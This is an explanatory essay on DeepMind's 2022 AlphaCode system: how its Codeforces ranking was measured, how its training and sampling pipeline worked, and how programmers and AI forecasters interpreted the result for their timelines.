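# AlphaCode in 2022 and how forecasters and commentators updated on it

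## What did AlphaCode achieve, and what does "top 54%" mean?

AlphaCode is an AI system that writes programs to solve programming contest problems. DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced it and released a preprint on 2 February 2022, and the journal *Science* published the paper on 8 December 2022. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a popular contest website, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. AI forecasters took the result as evidence about how fast the field was progressing, and some said it changed their expectations. Later systems have performed far better.

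The 54.3% figure stayed the same from preprint to journal. A TensorFlow forum post, *AlphaCode: competition-level code generation*, reproduces the first preprint's abstract, which includes the figure, and GeekWire reported the same figure from the *Science* paper in December. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) adds in its later abstract that the evaluations were simulated.

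### A contest problem and its tests

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve newly set problems, typically five to ten in about three hours. Codeforces runs such contests weekly and has more than 500,000 active users.

Li and colleagues illustrate the task with a Codeforces problem called Backspace. The program is given two strings of letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* from left to right but can press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if some choice of key presses leaves exactly *t* on the screen, and NO otherwise.

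Every entrant sees the example tests, which are a few sample inputs listed under the problem statement with their correct outputs. One shows that "ababa" can become "ba", and another shows that it cannot become "bb". Codeforces judges each submission on hidden tests. For Backspace, the first hidden test has ten pairs of strings, many longer than the samples, and over a hundred harder tests follow. A program has to get all of them right within two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Since the strings can run to 100,000 letters, a program that tried every combination of key presses would not finish in time.

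The program compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it keeps them and moves one step left in both. If they differ, the last letter of *s* must be removed, and pressing Backspace instead of typing it also deletes the letter before it, so the program drops two letters from *s* and compares again. With "ababa" and "bb", the final "a" does not match "b", so the program drops two letters, leaving "aba". The same step then leaves "a", which does not match either, so the answer is NO.

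AlphaCode found this method and wrote it in about 25 lines of clumsy Python. On the day of the announcement, the user Una_Shem opened a Codeforces thread in which readers noticed that the code keeps deleting items from the front of a list, which is slow when the list is long. They suspected it would exceed the time limit, but another user resubmitted it and it ran in time.

Entrants earn points for each problem they solve, with more points for harder problems and penalties for slow or wrong submissions. Codeforces uses a competitor's contest results to compute a rating similar to an Elo rating in chess. Problems also have difficulty ratings, which range from 800 to 3500, and the problem Backspace is rated 1500.

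### How DeepMind measured the ranking

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. It never entered a live contest. The training data ended on 14 July 2021, so the system could not have seen the problems.

For each contest, the researchers simulated a two-hour session in which 7,500 of Google's AI chips continuously generated candidate programs, and a filter kept those that passed the example tests. AlphaCode could submit at most ten programs per problem, with one after about a tenth of the session, five halfway through and the rest near the end, or sooner if enough candidates had accumulated. The researchers sent these programs to Codeforces after the real contests were over, and the site's judge ran them on the hidden tests. They then applied the contest's penalties for wrong submissions and simulated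 time, and checked where the resulting score would have ranked on the official scoreboard.

They did this three times, with average rankings of 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The abstract's 54.3% is the mean of the three. To save computing, they reused the first run's programs in the second and third runs, shuffling the order and choosing again which ones to submit. The spread between runs therefore understates how much the result could vary with a newly trained model, or even with new programs from the same model.

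AlphaCode's average ranking would have been top 48.4% if every correct program had arrived with no time penalty, and top 77.2% with the maximum penalty. How quickly it finds a correct program depends on how many chips it runs on, so a much smaller cluster would have moved its ranking towards 77.2%. The 54% estimate is closer to the no-penalty figure because both people and AlphaCode tend to solve easy problems early.

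AlphaCode also had help that entrants in a live contest don't get. Some problems accept several correct outputs, and for these the researchers replaced the output in the example tests with the one that most human solutions produced, which they could know only after the contest. Li and colleagues call the advantage slight, but it affected about five of the 23 different problems that AlphaCode solved across all three runs. Some of those 23 took more than ten submissions.

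### Slightly below the median entrant

The percentage is the share of entrants who did better, so lower is better. At 54.3%, AlphaCode ranked slightly below the median entrant and ahead of about 46% of the field. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) described it as about level with the median competitor, which is fair.

AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3%, but its results ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. In the first run it solved 15 problems over the ten contests, never more than three in one contest, and 12 of them had difficulty ratings of 1100 or below. Li and colleagues mention a problem rated 1800 among the successes, but AlphaCode solved it only in the third run, after 91 wrong submissions, so it does not count towards the 54.3%.

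Because AlphaCode solved so few problems, small penalties could change its rank a lot. In one contest, it solved only the easiest problem within its ten submissions in all three runs. In two runs its first submission was correct, and it ranked in the top 47.2% and 48.9%. In the other run it made four wrong submissions first, finished a few minutes later, and fell to 91.2%. Most of the contestants ranked between those results must have solved only that problem too.

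Li and colleagues also used the ten placements to estimate a Codeforces rating for AlphaCode. They calculated what its rating would have become had it entered the contests in order, and averaged over the three runs. The resulting estimate of 1238 puts AlphaCode in the top 28% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months.

The two percentages describe different groups. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger competitors enter contests more often, so the entrants in a given contest are stronger on average than the user base as a whole. In a hypothetical case, suppose that of 100 active users, 28 are better than AlphaCode and enter every contest, while the other 72 enter one contest in three. A typical contest then has 28 stronger entrants and 24 weaker ones, which puts AlphaCode in the top 28% of users but only the top 54% of contest entrants.

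Both figures compare AlphaCode with people who choose to enter programming contests, which most programmers never do. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, objected to a headline that called the system as good as an average human programmer, and pointed out that DeepMind had not claimed this. *Science*, as quoted in ETCentric's *Deepmind's AlphaCode AI Can Program Like Human Coders* (2022), compared the performance to that of "a novice programmer with a few months to a year of training". Yujia Li, the paper's first author, told GeekWire that AlphaCode solved around 30% of problems in ten submissions, while top programmers solve more than 90% in one.

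### The time limit

Some readers objected in February 2022 that the comparison with people was uneven because human entrants are limited mainly by time. A contest may allow two and a half hours for six problems, and a decent programmer who cannot finish in that time could solve the same problems within a week. Extra time probably helps a programmer much more than it helps a chess player choosing a move. On this view, a rank among people working under a short time limit is weak evidence about ability.

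AlphaCode did work to the same clock, if with 7,500 chips. Li and colleagues also tried something a little like giving it more time: in the second and third runs they recorded what happened without the limit of ten submissions, which Codeforces rules permit. AlphaCode then used 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4, and its average ranking improved to 48.8%. (A figure of 49.7%, with 29 submissions, also circulated around the announcement. The arXiv version of the paper has 48.8%, and nothing turns on the difference.)

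Even this small improvement is partly due to averaging over different runs. The 54.3% average includes the poor first run, but the 48.8% average does not. Over the second and third runs alone, AlphaCode averaged about 51.4% with the submission limit, so removing the limit improved its ranking by roughly two and a half percentage points.

AlphaCode barely moved up the scoreboard with twelve times as many attempts per solved problem, so the cap on submissions was not what kept it near the median. But this also partly supports the critics, because a person given a week would probably climb a long way. More computing would have been a closer match for more thinking time, and that helped slowly too. On DeepMind's validation problems, going from 100,000 candidate programs per problem to a million raised the share solved from 31.8% to 34.2%. The ranking is a reasonable account of how AlphaCode would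 do in a two-hour contest, but it probably overstates how well AlphaCode compares with what the same people could solve without a time limit.

### Against earlier systems

Li and colleagues reported that earlier systems solved around 1 to 5% of problems in existing datasets. Their own best result was 34.2%, with at most ten submissions per problem, on CodeContests, the dataset of contest problems they built and released with AlphaCode. The same model solved 29.6% of a later set of problems, with 100,000 candidates per problem.

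It is tempting to read this as a jump from 3% to 34%, but the two numbers come from different problems, different tests and very different amounts of sampling. The tests in CodeContests are also more lenient than Codeforces about speed. Li and colleagues checked a selection of accepted programs by hand and found that 4% were wrong, but that 46% were either wrong or too slow. A user in the thread that Una_Shem started submitted seven programs that DeepMind's demonstration site marked as correct, and Codeforces accepted one of them. (The contest ranking does not have this problem, because there Codeforces did the judging.)

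A better comparison uses APPS, a 2021 benchmark of 10,000 programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. OpenAI had already published APPS results for Codex, its 2021 code-writing model. Li and colleagues ran a small version of AlphaCode on the same problems with the same three-second time limit per test. In each row below, the model generated the stated number of programs per problem and submitted five that passed the example tests.

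| Model | Programs generated | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 1,000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 1,000 | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 50,000 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

When AlphaCode and Codex had the same number of programs to choose from, AlphaCode solved about one and a half times as many competition problems but clearly fewer introductory ones. With fifty times as many programs, it solved two and a half times as many competition problems as Codex. This is real progress on hard problems, but well short of a tenfold improvement.

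This comparison is fairer but still uneven. AlphaCode had extra training on APPS problems, while Codex was given only one worked example. However, this AlphaCode had a twelfth of Codex's parameters and lacked several parts of the full system, because APPS does not contain the information they need. The full system would presumably have done better. The APPS tests are also loose. Li and colleagues checked a selection of accepted programs by hand and found that 60% were wrong. Oddly, the small AlphaCode scored 7.06% at competition level with five programs and no filtering, well above the 4.58% it scored when it could choose five from 1,000. Differences of a few points in that column are weak evidence.

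## How did AlphaCode get from a million programs to ten submissions?

AlphaCode did better on APPS the more programs it generated, and the full system generated far more. In DeepMind's largest experiments, a language model wrote a million programs for each problem. Automatic checks then discarded nearly all of them and picked at most ten to submit.

### Training the model

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Li and colleagues trained it in several sizes, up to 41 billion parameters, starting with 715 GB of public code from GitHub in 12 programming languages. They cut each file at a random point, gave the network the first part and trained it to predict the rest. The resulting network could write plausible code but couldn't solve contest problems. At this stage, a version with 1 billion parameters solved none of DeepMind's validation problems,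 even with 13,000 samples (complete programs generated by the model) per problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a smaller, more relevant dataset called CodeContests. Each problem statement in it comes with hundreds of correct and incorrect programs that people submitted. The dataset has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems for comparing versions of the system, and 165 test problems. The validation problems appeared in the two months or so after the training data ended, and the test problems came later.

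Li and colleagues changed the standard fine-tuning method in several ways, including tempering. The network scored every possible next token (a short piece of code) and converted the scores into probabilities. During training, the researchers divided the scores by 0.2 before this conversion, which widened the gaps between them. The network learned less extreme scores as a result, so its later output was more varied and less closely fitted to the training programs.

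Value conditioning labels each training submission as correct or incorrect, so the network can learn from wrong programs without imitating them. This is useful because 73% of the C++ submissions in the training set are wrong. When AlphaCode attempts a new problem, the label is always "correct solution".

GOLD weights each token in a training solution according to *P*, the probability the network already gives that token. Standard training pushes the network to give some probability to every human solution, but a contest entrant needs only one that works. DeepMind set the weight to the square root of *P*, with a minimum of 0.05, so a token with probability 81% gets a weight of 0.9 and one with probability 1% gets 0.1. The network therefore improves most at approaches it can already partly reproduce.

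### The tests in CodeContests

Codeforces does not display its longer tests in full, so the problems that DeepMind collected often lacked the large inputs that catch slow or subtly wrong programs. With those tests alone, 62% of the accepted programs that Li and colleagues checked were false positives, which passed every test but were wrong. The researchers made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that had too few tests. These changes cut the false-positive rate to the 4% mentioned earlier, though many slow programs still passed.

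The slow programs distort some of the results. With 100,000 samples per problem, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 7.8% of validation problems rated 2400 to 2700, but apparently 31.6% of those rated 3200 to 3500, the hardest on the site. Li and colleagues attribute this to loose tests and the small number of problems. The top group has only eight problems, but they add about two percentage points to the overall solve rate. On the test set, the model solved no problems in that range.

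A later audit, *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that only 67.1% of the tests in CodeContests were valid. Randomly altering an input can break the problem's rules, for example by adding a loop to a network that the problem statement says has none. An invalid test can reject a correct program or let a wrong one through. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new tests and revise them repeatedly, but its tests still accept about 9% of wrong submissions and reject about 11% of correct ones. Solve rates on CodeContests are good for comparing versions of AlphaCode, but I would not read much into their absolute level.

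### From a million samples to ten

AlphaCode writes half of its samples in Python and half in C++. After a contest, Codeforces gives problems difficulty ratings and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", which hint at the solution method. AlphaCode's training examples included these ratings and tags. A new problem has neither, so AlphaCode attaches a random rating and random tags to each sample to vary the methods it tries.

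The tags change what the model writes. One validation problem gives a prime number and asks for two smaller numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide it. In about 2,000 samples with each tag, the 1-billion-parameter model produced 29 correct programs under "number theory" and 9 under "brute force". Across the validation set, new random tags for every sample worked about as well as the true tags (13.5% of problems solved against 13.3%). Using one random set of tags for all the samples on a problem lowered the rate to 11.9%.

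AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests. An average of 0.73% of the 41-billion-parameter model's programs passed, which leaves about 7,300 out of a million. The pass rate varied greatly between problems and was clearly above zero on only about a third of them. On 9 of the 117 validation problems, none of the million programs passed.

Many of the programs that pass the example tests are still wrong. For Backspace, the problem described earlier, a program could check only whether *s* ends with *t* and pass all four example tests. But "axyb" can become "ab" by pressing Backspace instead of typing "y", and the program would print NO.

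To choose among the survivors, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write test inputs from a problem statement. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and groups the programs whose outputs all match. An input like "axyb" and "ab" would separate the shortcut from the correct method. Nobody needs to know the right outputs, because the programs are only compared with each other. Even an invalid input can help tell them apart.

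AlphaCode then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, until it has submitted ten. If there are fewer than ten groups, it returns to the largest and repeats the process. Correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways, so programs from the largest groups are the most likely to be correct. A common mistake can still produce a large group, which is one reason to have ten attempts.

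### What more samples buy

Li and colleagues report two scores. The first, 10@k, is the share of problems solved when AlphaCode generates *k* samples and submits at most ten of them. The second, pass@k, is the share solved when it may submit all *k*, which is how well it would do if it always submitted a correct program when it had one. Pass@k remained much higher than 10@k, so AlphaCode often wrote a correct program but didn't submit it.

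With clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model's 10@k score on the validation problems was 21.0% at 1,000 samples, 26.2% at 10,000, 31.8% at 100,000 and 34.2% at a million. The score rose roughly log-linearly, by an average of 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples.

At that rate, getting from 34.2% to 50% would take another 3.6 tenfold increases, to about 4 billion samples per problem. Reaching 90% would take about 5 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁸). These figures are probably optimistic, because the gains shrink as the number of samples grows. The last tenfold increase added only 2.4 points, and if each further one added the same, 50% would need about 4 trillion samples. The much smaller 1-billion-parameter model generated 4.74 samples per second on each chip. At that speed, generating 4 billion samples for one problem would take all 7,500 chips from the contest simulation about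 31 hours.

Li and colleagues answer that better models have steeper slopes. The table below uses their validation scores without clustering and extends each model's average slope to 50%.

| Parameters | Solved with 1,000 samples | Solved with 1 million | Gain per tenfold increase | Samples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.4% | 24.2% | 3.9 points | 3.6 trillion |
| 9 billion | 16.9% | 30.1% | 4.4 points | 33 billion |
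| 41 billion | 16.9% | 31.8% | 5.0 points | 4.6 billion |

The last column extrapolates a long way, so only its orders of magnitude matter, but a gain of about one point in slope cuts the samples needed by a factor of nearly 800. Each sample from a larger model takes more compute, but Li and colleagues found that larger models eventually did better even with the same amount of sampling compute.

Sampling also works only if the model sometimes writes a correct program. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that taking more samples raised the pass@k score of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, more than 300-fold from 0.02% on CodeContests. But Pythia models solved no problems, even with 10,000 samples.

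Davis applied the same kind of arithmetic to program length. If a 20-line program takes a million samples and the number grows exponentially with length, then a 200-line program, typical of a second-year computer science assignment, might take 10⁶⁰. Davis said that only an experiment could settle the question. Scott Aaronson passed on a similar observation from a colleague in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. I think the estimate goes wrong as a forecast because it holds the quality of the model fixed. Later systems improved mainly through better models and needed far fewer samples.

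### Which parts helped

Li and colleagues started with a plain 1-billion-parameter model already trained on GitHub code and added AlphaCode's other components one at a time. The scores are again for ten submissions per validation problem.

| Component added | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Predicting hidden words in the problem statement | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
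| Tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Value conditioning and prediction | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Value conditioning and GOLD helped most with few samples, when the quality of each one matters. The value row also includes the effect of a small extra training task, predicting whether a submission is correct. Clustering did not help at 1,000 samples, when few programs survive the example tests, but it added 4.2 points at a million. In the last column, it is the only step whose 95% confidence interval does not overlap with the previous step's. The other steps add about a point each, and any one of those gains could be partly noise, but together the steps clearly help.

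The GitHub training made a bigger difference than any of these. With 100,000 samples and no clustering, a model with that training solved 21.5% of problems, while one of the same size without it solved 10.5%. Surprisingly, a model first trained on general text with some code mixed in reached 21.2%.

### Was it copying?

DeepMind said in its announcement that nobody could solve these problems by duplicating old solutions or trying every related algorithm. Li and colleagues tested the claim about duplication by submitting one solution from each training problem to every validation problem, which solved 0% of them. When they split the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1%, so splitting by date kept some copied solutions from passing.

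To check whether AlphaCode had copied large pieces of its training data, Li and colleagues found the longest stretch of text that each of 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions shared with that data. They did the same for human solutions. AlphaCode's matches were slightly longer on average, but fewer were very long. Under 1% of its solutions shared more than 600 characters with CodeContests, against about 3% of human ones. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading the input. The researchers also went through 50 solutions piece by piece and found no copied core logic. Exact matching would miss a borrowed method with the variables renamed, but human competitors also reuse methods from old problems.

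In an independent study from August 2022, *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues compared 44 of AlphaCode's published programs, which solve 22 problems, with 31,736 human programs for the same problems. They scored similarity by the share of three-token sequences that two programs have in common, where 1 means the sequences are all the same. On average, an AlphaCode program's closest human match scored 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs matched a human one exactly, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating.

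AlphaCode can't have copied those programs, because people wrote them for problems newer than its training data. Easy problems have short, obvious solutions, so many people write similar programs independently. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues did not report how closely human programs match each other, so it's hard to tell whether 0.56 is high. Their speed tests are more informative. On the largest inputs that the problems allow, more than a third of the C++ programs ran past five seconds, which fits Li and colleagues' findings about slow programs.

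### Was it blind search?

Small changes to a problem's wording could sharply reduce AlphaCode's success rate, which suggests that it did more than recognise the general type of problem and try everything related. Li and colleagues tested this on the simple task of finding the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. With the original wording, 17.1% of the 1-billion-parameter model's samples were correct. The figure fell to 0.1% when they changed "maximum" to "minimum", but rose to just over 19% when they described the same task at greater length.

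The 0.1% needs explaining, since finding the minimum is no harder than the original task. Li and colleagues take it as evidence that the model followed the text. This reading makes sense only if they scored every version against the original task, as they seem to have done, so that a correct program for the minimum counted as a failure. The result is striking, but it comes from a single easy problem.

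Other tests gave more mixed results. When the researchers swapped up to six variable names inconsistently, which makes a problem nonsensical, the share of problems solved fell only from 13.5% to 10.1%. When they deleted words with a probability of 40%, the model still solved 6.7%. It evidently used the details of the text, but it could often guess the task from fragments. It also had trouble finding the key idea. On one problem, 12% of samples were correct with the original story, compared with 55% with a single sentence stating what to compute.

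Davis wrote that DeepMind had trained the proverbial typing monkeys "to a remarkable degree" but still needed a lot of them, which I think is about right. Davis also pointed out that people had written the code that filters and selects programs, with little or no machine learning in it. The model that writes inputs for clustering is an exception. By contrast, J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, stressed in a *Science* commentary quoted by GeekWire that AlphaCode has no explicit built-in knowledge of how computer code is structured. Both are correct, because Kolter was describing how AlphaCode writes programs and Davis was mostly describing how it chooses among them.

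Davis also argued that AlphaCode depended heavily on example tests, and that without them its success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. It did depend on them, since Li and colleagues found that generating more samples did not help at all without the filter. But the factor of 100 better describes the drop in the odds that a single submission is correct than the drop in the share of problems solved. On the problem where 12% of samples were correct, ten unfiltered picks would include a correct one about 73% of the time. The loss would be much worse on hard problems, where correct samples are rare.

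In March 2022 Davis added the concern that AlphaCode might have learned to expect a fixed input layout and might fail if it changed. Every problem Davis had looked at began its input with the number of tests and then listed them in order. Li and colleagues found that removing the section of the statement that specifies the input and output cut the share of problems solved from 13.8% to 4.8%, so the model was using that section and not just assuming a format. But the section also covers details that differ between problems, and none of Li and colleagues' rewordings changed the overall layout, so Davis's concern remains untested.

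## How surprised were commentators, and how far did they change their minds?

In February 2022 many people called AlphaCode astonishing, but few of them gave a new date for any AI milestone. Someone could be surprised that a program had ranked in the middle of a contest scoreboard, be unimpressed by its method, and keep the same timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some high level of general ability). Davis called the result "astonishing" in a short comment that also compared the method to monkeys typing and gave no timeline.

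### Contest programmers

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said in DeepMind's announcement that the results "exceeded my expectations". He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require an entrant to invent an algorithm, which is harder than writing the code for it. Petr Mitrichev, a top competitive programmer who worked at Google, was "very impressed" that AlphaCode could make progress at all. DeepMind chose both statements, so they are weak evidence of how contest programmers in general felt.

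Mirzayanov called AlphaCode's abilities impressive in *Problem-solving algorithm*, an article in ITMO News, published by the Russian university where Mirzayanov taught. Mirzayanov expected AI to become a helper for routine work but not to replace people on complex programming work, especially in industry. Contests suit this kind of research, Mirzayanov said, because each problem comes with a formal task, examples and an automatic judge. The result had changed Mirzayanov's view of what a program could do in a contest but apparently had little effect on Mirzayanov's expectations for the profession.

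Opinion was more divided in the Codeforces thread that Una_Shem started. One popular reply, with a net score of 273 votes, called AlphaCode amazing but doubted that AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years. AI did so far sooner. Another reply, with 148 votes, came from someone who had given up on becoming a professional Go player after DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared, and who "really panicked" at the news. This person argued that AlphaCode's programs already used binary search and bit operations correctly, so there was no strong barrier to using harder standard algorithms. Good Go players had also given AlphaGo no chance before it beat the champion Lee Sedol.

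A third user drew the opposite lesson from Go, arguing that AlphaCode's rating of about 1300 showed how hard contest programming was. DeepMind's game-playing systems, the user said, had been stronger than the best humans when they first appeared. Someone replied that the difference might just be training data, since a Go program can produce endless new games by playing against itself, while nobody had a good way of producing new contest problems. Another user suggested that if DeepMind had access to the private programs that generate Codeforces tests, it might be able to use something like reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

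These people had all seen the same rating but disagreed about what would happen next. They mostly argued by analogy with whichever earlier AI system they had in mind.

### Aaronson's talking dog

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, called AlphaCode "absolutely astounding" after working through some of its problems by hand. One of them tells a story about singers touring a ring of towns. Underneath it is a set of equations in which every unknown must be a positive whole number. With four unknowns, the first two equations look like this:

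*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d* = first total

4*a* + *b* + 2*c* + 3*d* = second total

The numbers on the left shift one place in each new equation. The standard method for solving such systems, Gaussian elimination, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, but this pattern allows a shortcut. Adding all four equations gives ten times the sum of the unknowns, and dividing by ten gives the sum. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 4*a* minus that sum, which gives *a*, and the other unknowns follow in the same way. If any of them is not a positive whole number, the answer is NO. AlphaCode got from the story to the equations and then to a fast solution.

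Aaronson granted most of the usual objections, including the million candidate programs and the artificial setting, but said to forget them. He compared AlphaCode, judged against the AI of 20 to 25 years earlier, to a dog that could hold conversations in English while people complained about its grammar.

Aaronson's amazement doesn't imply much of an update, because a system can be astounding by the standards of the late 1990s and still be roughly what someone who had followed Codex expected for 2022. Aaronson was confident that programming would now look different, but guessed in the comments that the profession would exist "quite far into the future". Customers rarely know exactly what they want, and Aaronson thought that fully automating programming would be as hard as automating any other intellectual work.

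Some commenters thought the dog comparison was too generous. One, called Akshat, described AlphaCode as "illusory progress", arguing that nobody could explain how it worked and that only a lack of hardware and money had prevented the same thing twenty years earlier. Aaronson replied that machine translation and face recognition had changed the world even though nobody understood them in detail either. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, J. Zico Kolter made a similar argument in the *Science* commentary, saying that AlphaCode did very well on tasks it had not seen before, regardless of how well it understood them.

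Another commenter, anon85, preferred to compare AlphaCode to a parrot. DeepMind had picked the singers example from dozens, each of which had taken about a million attempts, so it was roughly the best of 100 million programs. Anon85 still found that "incredibly impressive", but wanted to see a random selection of the failures, which would show what the model usually did with a problem statement. Aaronson agreed, and had also wanted to try some easier problems written by someone unfamiliar with contest conventions. Anon85's point about selection is a good objection to using the singers program as evidence of understanding, but it does not affect the contest ranking, which counted the failures too.

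Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, suggested the comparison of a dog that speaks in eloquent paragraphs but is little better than other dogs at extended reasoning. Alexander Kruel thought AlphaCode would improve quickly. Its largest model had 41 billion parameters and had not finished training, while language models with 280 billion already existed. Anon85 was unconvinced after hearing similar promises about self-driving cars and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player.

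### "A few months to a year"

Some of the most explicit discussion of timelines took place on an internet forum where people debate the risks of advanced AI. One member wrote up the AlphaCode paper while reading it, and asked others to predict the headline result before scrolling down. Their answers are missing from the text of the discussion, though they would have been a better measure of surprise than anything people said afterwards.

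The writer was surprised at how quickly the field had reached this result, called it evidence for shorter timelines, and thought a lot of people should probably update. But they also said AlphaCode was not "game-changing like AlphaGo". When a frightened newcomer asked whether human-level AI was now much nearer, the writer answered that it depended on how surprised you had been. Pressed for a number, they said the result might have shortened their own timelines by "a few months to a year", but added that they had started with longer timelines than most people on the forum and had no explicit date in mind.

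Moving the date by a year is a small change, about 3% for someone who expected human-level AI in 30 years. Without a starting date, the figure is more an impression of how big the news was than the result of a calculation.

The writer updated only a little, partly because the problems did not seem much harder than the ones Codex could solve. AlphaCode could write simple algorithms if it had enough tries, but that was a long way from improving the kind of code it was made of. The writer also thought that it relied on many separate tricks, such as filtering and clustering, that might not carry over to other tasks, and that the returns to sampling were poor.

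The writer illustrated the last point with a formula in which the percentage of problems solved is *C* × log₂(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of samples and *C* is roughly the percentage points gained from each doubling of *k*. If *C* were 1, solving every problem would take 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. AlphaCode solved about a third of problems with 100,000 samples, which makes *C* about 2. The writer said that they would be "scared or even terrified" if one or two innovations raised *C* to 10 or 20. Solving every problem would take about 1,000 samples if *C* were 10, and 31 if it were 20. Few people in these discussions said so clearly what would change their minds. The newcomer objected that logarithmic growth didn't sound so bad, since people rarely write a correct program at the first attempt either. They do rarely succeed at first, but they fix their mistakes between attempts, while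 AlphaCode generated each sample independently.

The case for a larger update was that DeepMind had made a big improvement with few deep insights, and sooner than many people expected. On APPS, a small version of AlphaCode without several of its usual components had solved about twice as many competition problems as Codex, and the writer guessed that AlphaCode might prove three times as capable in a fair comparison. DeepMind also had obvious improvements left to try, such as finishing the training of the larger models, using more data, or connecting the system to a database of algorithms.

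AlphaCode seemed to need few insights, which was alarming, but many tricks, which was reassuring. Both descriptions fit, but the tricks mattered less than the forum discussion implied. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pre-training and heavy sampling contributed more to performance than all the added components combined, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to AI in general. The poor returns to sampling were a better reason than the tricks for a small update, as long as one didn't expect the models themselves to improve much.

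### Gradual or abrupt progress

The forum members also argued about whether AlphaCode was evidence for "Paul-verse" or "Eliezer-verse", named after Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who disagree about how AI will transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their positions. Christiano expects a fairly smooth acceleration, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, though he gives an abrupt change about a one-in-three chance. He argues that a powerful technology usually follows a slightly worse version that is already useful. Yudkowsky expects a more sudden break. He argues that the Wright brothers did not succeed by making the wings of a failed aeroplane four times as long, and that powerful AI will likewise depend on someone finding what was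 missing.

The writer of the forum post thought AlphaCode looked more like what Christiano expected, because many small improvements had added up to a large one. The same gain from a single change would have pointed to Yudkowsky's view. When someone asked whether faster progress favoured Yudkowsky anyway, the reply was that Christiano also considered quite fast progress possible, so the speed might fit Yudkowsky's view better while the way it happened fitted Christiano's.

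Fast progress is weak evidence about whether AI takeoff will be gradual or sudden. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated that question in September 2021, they worked from an essay by Christiano with a section called "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI improves gradually, it becomes useful earlier and changes the world more before the most powerful systems arrive. Someone who agrees with Christiano should therefore expect impressive results early on.

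Updating properly on AlphaCode means comparing how likely it was on each view. The forum writer tried this and guessed that AlphaCode was likelier on Christiano's view, but admitted to not understanding Yudkowsky's well enough to give numbers. Another member proposed in reply to replace both labels with more specific terms. This was sensible, since each label combined a claim about how fast AI improves with a claim about whether it improves in steps or jumps, and AlphaCode seemed to favour a different view on each. It was also weak evidence about jumps, because Yudkowsky's view allows for years of incremental results before a jump, so one more such result was only slightly less likely on his view than on Christiano's.

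### Does reading English help a model write code?

Jacob Pfau and the pseudonymous writer Gwern had a narrower argument about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Some people Pfau knew expected pre-training on natural language to keep improving code models as they grew. Pfau thought AlphaCode was strong evidence against this. Pfau and Gwern were discussing a table in which Li and colleagues compared models pre-trained on different data. Pre-training on GitHub code had worked slightly better than pre-training on MassiveText, DeepMind's general text collection, although the GitHub collection was much smaller (715 GB against about 10 TB).

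Gwern thought earlier research had largely settled how pre-training on text affects a model's ability to learn code. It gives the model a head start equivalent to some fixed number of extra examples. A model without the head start catches up if it has enough code, and 715 GB was plenty. But the head start still saves a lot of training, so Gwern thought DeepMind would have got more from the same computing budget by starting with Gopher, its existing large language model. Gwern also pointed out that nobody had tested text and GitHub code together, so the table could not show that adding text was useless.

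Pfau accepted much of this. In an earlier rough calculation, Pfau had found that by 2025, pre-training on text would stop improving performance, but had not expected to reach that point in early 2022. That is an update of about three years on one technical question, and Pfau did not connect it to general timelines. Pfau first doubted that the compute saving mattered much, since it seemed to be less than tenfold. Gwern replied that even a tenfold saving was well worth having when the language model already existed. Pfau eventually agreed that at 2025 prices, developers would take a two- to fivefold saving whenever they could.

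The table was weaker evidence than Pfau first suggested. Results for the two collections differ by only 0.3 percentage points in this comparison, and about 3 TB of MassiveText is GitHub code. The other collection is all code, so it is hard to tell from the similar results what MassiveText's text contributes.

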